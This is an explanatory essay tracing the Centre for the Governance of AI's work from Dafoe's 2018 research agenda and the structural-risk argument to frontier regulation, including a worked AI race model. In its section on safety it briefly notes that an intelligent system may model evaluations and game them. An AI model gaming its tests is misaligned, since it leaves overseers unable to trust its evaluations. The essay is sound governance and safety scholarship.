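# How the Centre for the Governance of AI moved from structural risk to frontier model regulation, 2018 to 2023

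## GovAI and its 2018 research agenda

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation that studies how governments, companies and international bodies ought to handle artificial intelligence. AI governance is the study and design of the norms, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. The neighbouring field of AI safety covers the technical problem of building systems that behave as their makers intend. GovAI began at the University of Oxford under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and much of its early work concerned international politics, including competition between great powers, the risk of war, and who would hold power in a world with very capable machines. In July 2023 GovAI researchers led a paper on a narrower subject, the regulation of the most capable AI models through safety standards, tests for dangerous abilities and perhaps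 licences. The best record of the early programme is the research agenda that Dafoe released in August 2018.

### A small team inside the Future of Humanity Institute

GovAI began at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including human extinction. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, helped make AI one of the institute's main subjects. According to Sandberg's insider account, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), members came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because someone would still have to get everyone building AI to use it. Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program to work on that problem.

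Allan Dafoe's doctoral work was on great-power politics and peace, with AI as a side interest. He used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, a program that could. Dafoe had meant to wait until he had tenure before working on AI, but after AlphaGo he wrote to Bostrom. He told this story in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

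GovAI dates its founding to 2018 and names two predecessors, a Yale group from 2016 and the Oxford programme from 2017. The 2018 founding was mostly a new name for the existing team. In its annual report for that year, GovAI said it now called itself a centre partly to signal its growth. It had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates from places such as Yale and ETH Zurich. Two new project managers, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, shared one and a half full-time posts. Anderljung was later the lead author of the 2023 paper. The "almost a dozen" people Dafoe mentioned in the podcast presumably include some of the affiliates.

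GovAI's money came from philanthropy. The annual report acknowledges support from the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation with a large programme on risks from advanced AI, the Leverhulme Trust, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The largest sum listed, £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, went to the Future of Humanity Institute as a whole. The sums more directly tied to GovAI were $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and a $250,000 grant on which the team worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang.

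The group produced more than ten pieces that year, a large output for its size. They included a survey of machine-learning researchers about when AI would outperform people, a report on malicious uses of AI that more than 50 news outlets covered, Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI strategy, and a manuscript by Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe on whether new technology favours attackers or defenders. None of the summaries in the annual report describes a proposal to regulate AI developers through domestic law.

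### Fifty-three pages of questions

Dafoe circulated a first draft of the agenda in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He wrote most of it. The people he thanked for comments included Bostrom, several GovAI colleagues and Dario Amodei, who was then at the AI company OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic.

The preface to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) is mostly disclaimers, two of which matter for any comparison with later work. Dafoe considered only extreme risks, but he did not claim that extreme outcomes were probable, or even that they were the most important ones. He focused on them because people often have to anticipate such risks early and markets are less likely to deal with them. He was also writing for readers who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct their money and effort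 to where they do the most good.

His other disclaimer was that the agenda deliberately had no single focus. He explained in the podcast that nobody yet knew which core problems were precise enough to work on separately, so he would rather match people to questions that suited their skills than send everyone after one supposedly best question. The number of pages a subject gets in the agenda is therefore only weak evidence of how much it mattered to him. He also warned that some topics outside his expertise might get less detail than they deserved.

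Dafoe began with a scenario set one year ahead. A leading AI laboratory sees profound progress coming and concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability in strategically important areas within 6 to 24 months. These might include hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis, engineering or AI research itself. The laboratory does not know which abilities will come first, how they will combine, how to build the system safely or how hard that will be. Dafoe saw the AI governance problem as preparing for this situation, "along with all other high-stakes implications of advanced AI".

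The scenario closely resembles the concerns of 2023. It has one private developer near the edge of what is possible, abilities that nobody can predict in detail, and little time to decide on safety and release. Dafoe drew broad questions from it, including what advice researchers should give to laboratories, governments, charities and publics, and what international arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing each other for short-sighted advantage, but he did not ask what a legislature should require of that one laboratory.

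### Four ways to catastrophe

From the scenario Dafoe moved to four sources of catastrophic risk.

Robust totalitarianism is the danger that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and cheap sensors could let rulers hold power permanently. One reason is that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not need the consent of officers and soldiers, who have sometimes refused to fire on their own people.

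AI could lead to war between great powers, possibly nuclear war. If it promised one state a decisive first strike or a large gain in power, a rival might attack out of fear before that state got the advantage. AI could also make a crisis escalate faster than people could manage. In the podcast, Dafoe gave the example of better analysis of satellite images and undersea sensor data, which might reveal the location of most missile submarines. States depend on those submarines to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

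The risk closest to the usual idea of dangerous AI is that developers build broadly superhuman systems whose aims do not fully match human values, which could lead to human extinction. Dafoe thought politics affected even this risk, and that the danger was much greater if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety work plausibly takes time and money.

Value erosion from competition is the slowest and least familiar of the four. Each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between its ultimate goals and what it must do to keep up with its competitors. An actor that keeps choosing its goals falls behind, while one that adapts may gain power but lose those goals. This can happen without anyone intending harm or any machine malfunctioning.

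Dafoe described all four as negative externalities, meaning harms that an activity does to people who are not responsible for it. A factory's smoke, for example, makes the neighbours ill, but the owner does not pay for their illness and so has too little reason to stop. Dafoe argued that the harms from AI would be harder to deal with than smoke because they may be extreme in size, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations. He concluded that building the right institutions, including norms and political arrangements, was plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for addressing the risks, and that without them it might take "nothing short of a technical miracle" to come through safely. He gave no argument that institutions would be close to sufficient, which is doubtful for a superhuman system that nobody knows how to align.

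Three of the four risks do not require a fault in any AI system. In a later passage, Dafoe called such risks "AI systemic risks", which emerge from many competing and cooperating agents and which new AI can amplify. He contrasted them with accident risks, which arise from one particular system that someone designed. His example of a systemic risk was inadvertent nuclear war, which need not be caused by an AI accident or misuse, because AI may change the strategic balance before states have built up the understanding and norms to cope. He called this framing relatively neglected, and in 2019 he and Remco Zwetsloot developed it under the name of structural risk.

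### Technical landscape, politics, ideals

The agenda divides its questions into three clusters, which Dafoe compared to parts of building a city. Work on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Work on AI politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses each want, and how they might harm one another. Work on AI ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan. Dafoe had presented an earlier version in a talk at Stanford that January. The last cluster was named "AI governance" in the abstract, CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018). The added word "ideal" identifies it as the study of what people would build if they could cooperate well enough.

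Under the technical landscape, Dafoe asked what advanced AI will be able to do, when, and whether its abilities will arrive one by one or all at once. One reason to expect a sudden jump was what he called overhang, an existing stock of some input, such as text on the internet, that people could use only after a breakthrough. In the podcast he imagined a machine that could read and integrate all of that text. Companies later trained large language models in a similar way.

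He also wanted researchers to measure the inputs to progress, above all computing power. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Dafoe cited a finding by Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI that the training compute of leading AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months over the previous five years, or more than tenfold each year. He was interested in compute for forecasting, because researchers who learned how performance grows with computing power, data and talent could predict progress and check their predictions. He mentioned controlling access to compute only in passing, and he proposed no threshold above which a rule would apply.

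The state of the technology also differed. The 2023 paper concerns a type of foundation model, which is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The term dates from 2021. In 2018, as Dafoe noted, AI systems were narrow, and each solved the problem it was trained for but generalised poorly beyond it. He wrote instead about "transformative AI", meaning advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, and deliberately left open what kind of system that would be. A regulator needs to specify what a rule covers, and in 2018 there was not yet a specific kind of system to name.

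The part of this cluster that bears most directly on regulation is the discussion of safety. Dafoe wanted to know the "safety production function", his term for how much safety a developer gets from a given amount of money, time, talent, testing or caution. He set out the range of opinion by cost:

- On the easy view, preventing catastrophe takes modest effort, perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of developing the system.
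- On the medium view it takes perhaps 10 to 100 per cent, and everything then turns on whether developers have reason to pay.
- On the hard view it costs more than the system itself, and may be close to impossible, like a moon landing without a single test launch.

People who hold the medium view disagree about incentives. Some think companies already have good reason to build safe systems, as bridge builders do. Others expect a few accidents to bring consumer pressure, lawsuits and regulation that correct the incentives. Dafoe added in a footnote that this assumes recoverable accidents come before unrecoverable ones. Still others think the world will muddle through, or that profit, power and overconfidence will defeat caution. Ordinary institutions may be enough if safety requires little sacrifice, but Dafoe thought the world might need more extreme solutions if it requires a lot and a small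 lead in performance is very valuable.

He also asked whether outsiders would be able to observe that a system is safe, since any external oversight depends on that. He repeated a warning from earlier writers on AI safety that tests may not be sufficient, because human overseers may not be able to recognise the problems in a very complex system, and because an intelligent system may model the test and game it. This was an early objection to the kind of pre-release evaluation that the 2023 proposal relies on.

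### Races, secrecy and the state

The cluster on AI politics covers topics including inequality, surveillance, trade and international security. Dafoe introduced international security with the words "Potentially most importantly". He expected military logic to dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic considerations once AI gave a strategic advantage.

One set of questions concerns secrecy and state control. In 2018 most researchers did basic AI work in the open because they wanted credit and believed in scientific openness. Dafoe thought this could change if people came to see AI as catastrophically dangerous or as a strategic asset. A state might then treat the research as a matter of national security and close it off. He saw a case for some closure. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, it is arguably better for the leaders to stop their capabilities from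 spreading. He asked how to close research or assets such as compute, partly or completely, and when a government should step in and with what legal tools. He also asked how private companies would respond and what harm secrecy might do. This is the closest the agenda comes to discussing a government taking control of its own country's AI companies, and the reason for doing so would be national security.

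Dafoe's account of race dynamics, in which competitors cut safety for fear of losing, starts from the large gains from being ahead of others, as opposed to being good in absolute terms. If making a system safe takes four months, a laboratory with a year's lead can do the work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead would lose the race by doing it. Its rival can reason in the same way, expects it to skip the work, and so feels pressed to skip it too. Both end up less careful than either would like. Besides safety, Dafoe listed transparency, accountability and democracy among the things that competitors trade away.

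The illustration suggests that races get more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. Dafoe called this plausible and important but asked whether it was robust, citing an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. The answer affects, among other things, the case for closing off research to protect a leader's margin. Dafoe also wanted to know whether allies could pool their efforts to hold a lead, how confident a leading team could be about its rivals' progress, and what might start a race in earnest. The shock of Sputnik had roused the public to a race in the 1950s, and Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which Leo Szilárd prompted, had alerted the US government to the atomic bomb.

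In the podcast, Dafoe was careful about the phrase "arms race" because perception alone can start one. He pointed out that Vladimir Putin was speaking off the cuff to schoolchildren about their science projects when he made his much-publicised remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that Putin went on to promise to share Russia's AI with the world. But a state that believes another considers AI strategic has to worry about how the other will act on that view, even if it doesn't share it.

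### Standards as a way out of the race

Dafoe listed the usual instruments of international politics as ways to avoid or end a race, from unspoken norms and loose agreements to treaties and permanent institutions. He then offered conjectures about when states would cooperate on transformative AI, and compared AI with other domains.

| Cooperation is likelier when | How AI looked to Dafoe in 2018 |
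|---|---|
| Both sides see great danger in failing to agree, or great gains from agreeing | Could be favourable, if they come to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk |
| They otherwise trust each other | Favourable: relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative compared with earlier arms races |
| They agree on what compliance would consist of | Unfavourable |
| Everyone can check compliance easily, publicly and fast | Unfavourable, though new technical methods might help |
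| A side that keeps the agreement loses little if the other breaks it | Unfavourable, with the same qualification |
| There is otherwise little to gain from breaking it | Unfavourable |

The judgement about China has held up least well. Most of the unfavourable rows reflect a practical difficulty with software that Dafoe explained in the podcast. In the 1940s, American planners of nuclear control could identify the steps in the fuel cycle that a country had no reason to take unless it was considering a bomb, and propose controlling the sites where those steps took place. An AI system that does a useful task can often do a harmful one too, and the economic reasons to build it are far stronger than they ever were for nuclear energy.

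The agenda treats safety standards as a means of arms control. Dafoe described four forms of outside body, each stronger than the last. An international safety agency would set and administer standards. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also verify compliance, rule on violations and authorise sanctions. A more powerful institution would enforce cooperation itself. The strongest, modelled on the abandoned American plans for atomic energy after 1945, would hold the dangerous materials itself and have a monopoly on the technology. Dafoe thought the standards agency "almost certainly worth pursuing and feasible", a rare firm recommendation in a document made up mostly of questions. It would be valuable because everyone would know what counted as compliance. For the stronger forms, he asked why great powers would give up so much and how to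 keep such a body from becoming tyrannical.

GovAI's 2018 agenda included standards and verification five years before the frontier paper, but in a different role. They were meant for states that feared one another, and verification meant checking whether a country was keeping its side of an agreement. They would affect a company training a model only through its government.

The cluster on ideal governance goes further than anything GovAI researchers proposed in 2023. Dafoe wrote that protecting the world from unaligned AI and other extreme dangers "may require centralized control over AI development", or extensive surveillance of AI projects and a ready ability to shut them down. He then asked which arrangement would infringe least on people's freedom, and how institutions could resist both capture by a would-be dictator and the tyranny of the majority. Security and autonomy seemed to him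 crucial principles in tension with each other. He acknowledged that this cluster was the least developed, both in the document and among people working on AI governance.

### One paragraph on regulation

The agenda covers domestic regulation in one paragraph, under the heading "Public Opinion and Regulation", and much of it is about Sputnik. American intelligence knew of the Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to play down the satellite, but public alarm still redirected American technology policy within months. Dafoe concluded that researchers should learn to anticipate such swings of opinion, for instance by presenting scenarios in surveys. He asked what public reactions might lead to "overly reactive policy and regulation", and whether regulating or taxing AI companies could become a campaign issue, as already seemed to be happening in Europe.

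Under this heading, Dafoe treated regulation as something that an alarmed public brings about and that experts should anticipate and perhaps restrain. He did not ask there what a good rule for AI developers would look like, who would enforce it or what it would cost. Elsewhere he mentioned regulation mainly in passing, as one possible response to accidents or as an analogy. He compared making an AI system pursue the right goals to building laws that lead profit-seeking firms to produce social value, and cited Enron and the Volkswagen emissions scandal as failures. He also listed, in a line each, some arrangements that a better understanding of safety might call for, such as protection for whistleblowers and technical verification of a system's properties, either of which a government could write into law. He thought domestic politics as a whole mattered less if very general AI was to arrive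 within ten years.

Dafoe's training and his warning about uneven coverage offer an innocent explanation for the brevity. GovAI's staff also had contact with policymakers. Dafoe had spoken at a hearing of the European Parliament's security and defence subcommittee, and in a January 2019 report GovAI described itself as actively advising governments and industry leaders on AI strategy. Three days after the agenda came out, the Future of Life Institute published *Governing AI* (Creighton 2018), a profile of the team. In it, Leung described work that was mainly strategic, covering China, relations between firms and governments, models of technology races, and the global distribution of talent and hardware. She said bluntly, "We don't have sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". The institute later changed the profile's title and explained in a note at the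 end that the article was not about regulating AI.

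## How the structural argument about AI risk works

Dafoe's idea that catastrophe can come from many competing actors, without a fault in any one AI system, took up only a short passage of the 2018 agenda. Six months later he developed it with Remco Zwetsloot, a doctoral student in political science at Yale and a GovAI affiliate. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) appeared in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, when governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans. People discussing those plans usually sorted the dangers into two kinds. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example by faking a video to cause political disruption. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road.

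### The last link in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the division between misuse and accidents useful but too narrow. A harm often has a long chain of causes, and people who consider only misuse and accidents will focus on the last one, either the person who abused the technology or the system that went wrong. As a result, governments and companies write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict plainly dangerous tools and punish culprits, but miss chances to intervene earlier.

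Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective to account for earlier causes of harm. Social scientists use "structure" for the environment and incentives in which people act, and "agency" for what a particular person does within them. The structural perspective focuses on how a technology changes the situation for everybody. It might make defensive moves look like preparations for attack, spread dangerous abilities widely, let a firm profit from harming the public or trade safety for performance, or convince competitors that the winner will take everything. A technology can have these effects even when it works as its makers intended.

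The approaches differ most clearly in what each would change. To prevent misuse, you would change a malicious person's motives or take away their access. To prevent an accident, you would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, the harm would be much less likely if one agent behaved differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent did. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow off.

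The structural claim is about the level of risk, which here means how often avalanches happen on a slope. Each avalanche still has a trigger, without which it would not have happened that day. Because the claim is about a class of situations, a single disaster can't confirm or refute it.

### Railways, missiles and a disabled brake

The article's first example is the outbreak of the First World War, which long predates modern AI. On one prominent reading, European railway timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This left little room for half-measures to governments that mostly believed they were defending themselves and were unsure what the others would do. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them, but they may have helped turn a crisis into a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate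 how much the railways mattered. The example also fits awkwardly with their own test, because a few rulers and generals made the decisions, and one of them might have stopped the war by acting differently.

In the structural argument, cause and effect run in both directions. AI can change the structure in which people act, and the existing structure can change how people build and use AI.

Their main example of AI changing structure is the nuclear danger Dafoe had described in his podcast interview, in which better surveillance exposes the weapons a state needs for retaliation. In a crisis, that state would have a reason to escalate first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. AI would have raised the risk of war even if the war involved no autonomous weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this was. They saw the same logic in cyber operations, where states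 already feel pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis, and in some economic harms. For example, AI might favour very large companies or make it more attractive to replace workers with machines.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used Uber's fatal self-driving crash in early 2018 as an example of structure affecting AI. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the pedestrian's death a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to prevent the crash with its emergency brake. Engineers had switched the brake off, fearing that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that more and better engineers might have helped, but that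 career and market pressures had also raised the risk.

This case passes the counterfactual test less easily than they implied. If those engineers had left the brake on, the pedestrian would presumably have lived, so one team could have prevented this death by acting differently. The next team would still have been under pressure to make the same choice. Later writers have adopted a stricter version of the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks), counts a harm as structural only if no change to one person's conduct, or to one AI system's alignment or safeguards, would have prevented it. By that definition, the Uber death was not a structural harm.

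*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) extends the reasoning about Uber to what happens inside organisations, arguing that they can drift toward failure without negligence or malice. This can happen even if they complete every model evaluation and red-teaming exercise (in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses), because the same organisational dynamics affect how those procedures are carried out. The paper draws this pattern from three historical technological disasters. Because the cases were chosen for ending badly, they don't show how many organisations under similar pressure avoided disaster, so the argument is more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

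### What the article asked governments to do

Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw regulation, which got one paragraph in the 2018 agenda, as the ordinary way to deal with structural risks within a country. Legislatures, agencies and courts change everyone's incentives at once by making rules and assigning liability. The biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence.

The structural argument gives more attention to the international problem because no authority stands above states. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons carried a serious risk of accidents. He still expected that the United States might adopt them if its adversaries did and American forces were too slow to compete with the machines. Better engineering can reduce the risk of accidents, but it can't remove the competitive pressure to accept that risk.

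The article ends with two recommendations. The first is to bring in social scientists and historians, many of whom study bad outcomes that nobody wanted, such as segregation and war. People worried about misuse were already consulting biotechnology experts, and people worried about accidents were consulting engineers, but few social scientists outside economics had paid attention to AI.

The other recommendation is to spend more time on norms and institutions that bind many actors together, since one company or country often can't reduce a structural risk alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that such an arrangement needs a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means to monitor compliance, and the political ability to punish violations. They cited as precedents the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty,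 which the United States left in 2002. They wanted this work to start during relative calm, so that countries would not have to argue about how to deliberate once the danger was close.

### A race between two developers

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described competitive pressure in words. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already modelled it mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute that the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016.

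In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

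Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. When μ is large, a team gains little by dropping its precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest version assumes that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams choose s, and then one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains about ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster,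 which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

Suppose two developers, A and B, are competing, with e = 1 and μ = 1. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about real companies. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and no disaster happens, so each expects a payoff of 0.50. If A lowers its safety to 0.8, B wins only when its capability exceeds A's by more than 0.2, which happens 32 per cent of the time. A wins the other 68 per cent and avoids disaster in 80 per cent of those cases, so A expects 0.54 and B only 0.32. If B also lowers its safety to 0.8, each again wins half the time but now expects only 0.40.

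| Payoff to A, payoff to B | B keeps total safety | B cuts to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps total safety | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| A cuts to 0.8 | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

A does better by cutting no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore cut, although both would prefer the top left outcome, where neither cuts. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Developers keep cutting safety below 0.8. Against a rival at 0.8, a developer does better at about 0.7, and the incentive to cut continues until both reach 0.5, the value the formula gives. At that point, cutting another 0.01 would add one percentage point to the chance of winning a prize worth 0.5, a gain of 0.005. It would also lower safety by one percentage point in the half of races the developer would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The probability of disaster is now 50 per cent, and each developer expects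 0.25, half of what total safety would have given them. Each still wins half the races, so cutting safety has given neither an advantage.

In this example, both developers choose total safety if enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 or if μ doubles. With five developers instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it would help to build trust, share discoveries, merge teams or agree on common aims, and to steer research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study another way to make the race less intense, in which firms promise in advance to share very large profits.

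"Racing to the Precipice" shows, surprisingly, that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to improve their chances of winning. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by undercutting its safety by more than the leader's lead. The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety is 0.3. In the two-developer example, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent when no team knows any capability, and either kind of knowledge raises it to about 67 per cent. The 2018 agenda's conjecture that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks holds exactly when all capabilities are public.

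The information in the model is about how capable the teams are. The model doesn't cover inspections that check precautions without revealing capabilities, so it isn't necessarily an argument against the verification that Dafoe wanted for international agreements.

### How far to trust the race model

Armstrong and colleagues assumed a single finish line and a great advantage in reaching it first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then all at OpenAI, questioned both assumptions. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think they often do better than the first entrant. AI development might also be an endless race to stay ahead. The three expected developers to feel some pressure to hurry even then, but they presented their paper as an analysis of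 the more pessimistic scenarios.

They also pointed out that competition often makes products safer. Buyers will pay more for a product they can tell is safe, and a company that sells a dangerous one may lose its reputation or be sued. Askell and colleagues thought these incentives were weaker for AI. Customers have trouble judging the safety of a complex machine-learning model, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it, as a car's faulty brakes endanger pedestrians. So competition leads developers to neglect the part of safety that doesn't help them win customers. The race model gives developers a stronger reason to be careful, because it includes only the competing teams, who suffer the disaster themselves.

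Their five conditions for cooperation correspond to parts of the table above. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they gain a lot from cooperating (0.50), lose little if the other side cheats (0.32), gain little by cheating (0.54) and do badly if everyone cheats (0.40). The fifth condition is trust, meaning each company's belief about whether the other will cooperate (the column). The list is close to the one in Dafoe's agenda, applied to companies instead of states.

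Economists have since built models in which developers can react to one another over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low, but not when it is high. When they cannot see each other's capabilities, it is harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This contrasts with the 2013 finding that ignorance is safer, which seems to depend on the teams choosing only once. I would not base a policy of secrecy on the 2013 finding.

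Some critics reject the payoffs that the model assigns to racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the gains, underweight the dangers, and forget that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave when the payoffs are fixed. Participants played a two-player race in which unsafe steps paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind drove people to take the unsafe steps, which suggests watching the developer in second place as closely as the leader. However, the risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, and playing a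 game is very different from making decisions in a company with lawyers and a board.

### Dafoe's wider version of 2020

In a 2020 essay on how AI governance research could do good, Dafoe connected structural risk to the question of what advanced AI will be like. He described three perspectives, which he regarded as compatible.

From the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is a machine agent vastly more capable than people. Its developers have to make it safe, but they have a strong incentive to cut corners if they believe they are in a winner-take-all race. If they succeed, somebody has to decide who controls the system and who shares in the benefits, a decision Dafoe compared to writing a constitution.

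In the ecology perspective, there are many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Allan Dafoe cited the economist Robin Hanson, who describes a world where evolved machine agents displace humans economically without any single moment of takeover. He also cited Eric Drexler, who expects many superhuman but narrow services instead of one general agent.

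The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. On this view, even fairly mundane AI could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheap, concentrate markets in a few firms and weaken nuclear stability. This perspective is closest to how most economists think, and Dafoe found the structural argument most useful here. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombing and climate change, but it is hard to name a person or company whose negligence or malice caused any of them.

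The essay also gave people who care mainly about human extinction a reason to take diffuse harms seriously. Dafoe borrowed the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that makes extinction or a comparable catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy. Likewise, polarised democracies or a tense balance of power might make everything else about AI harder to manage.

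Dafoe argued that the more weight someone gives to superintelligence, especially if it could arrive soon, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the few groups likely to build it and help them get their safety practices right. Someone who gives more weight to the other perspectives has more need of economists, security scholars and officials from many fields. He wanted a broad portfolio and called the field he hoped for a metropolis. GovAI's 2023 proposal was aimed at a small number of leading developers, which is consistent with the superintelligence perspective whether or not GovAI expected superintelligence.

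He predicted that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, because too much would depend on unforeseeable circumstances. The outcome of the American attempt to bring atomic weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946 had depended on espionage, personalities and the details of uranium production. He guessed, without offering data, that about 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research lay in things other than its findings, such as trained people, credibility and contacts. But he allowed that written solutions become more valuable as particular problems grow clearer and more urgent.

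### Perspective or category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called structure a perspective, but others soon treated it as a category of risk. In the same year, Askell and colleagues wrote of "structural risks" that don't quite fit under narrow definitions of accident and misuse, such as joblessness and military conflict. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites the Lawfare article for structural risks. The 2025 Google DeepMind paper has four categories: misuse, misalignment (the AI knowingly does what its developer didn't intend), mistakes and structural risks. It describes the structural category as much bigger than the others and says each risk in it often needs a bespoke approach.

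Treating structural risk as a leftover category makes it easy to postpone. It also hides cases like Uber's, where competitive pressure causes what looks like an ordinary accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stays closer to the original idea by treating race dynamics as something that amplifies the other risks.

Drawing on a talk by Zwetsloot, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argued in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can ask how important incentives are to a particular risk, or how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures.

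They did think the perspective drew attention to two interesting groups of risks, which matched the two directions described in 2019. In "AI risks with structural causes", incentives push people to build or use AI dangerously. Besides the Uber crash, they gave the example of researchers who publish language models to gain reputation, which other people then use to mass-produce misinformation. In "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", the immediate harm need not involve AI, as with a nuclear war that better surveillance made more likely. They accepted that both groups overlap with accidents and misuse.

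In a later comment under the post, Clarke went further and called this sort of classification mostly an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". A reader had complained that the post still described the Uber crash partly as an accident, when the engineers must have known that disabling the brake would make the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed. The important point for him now was that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could call a risk structural if it was mostly about incentives, but he thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

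The AI researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that the two older terms leave out the most likely route to catastrophe, in which developers knowingly take some risk with everyone's lives for a large personal benefit. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have seen it coming, and "misuse" suggests a villain. He thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change. Critics disputed his reading of "accident". Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers simply need to be more careful.

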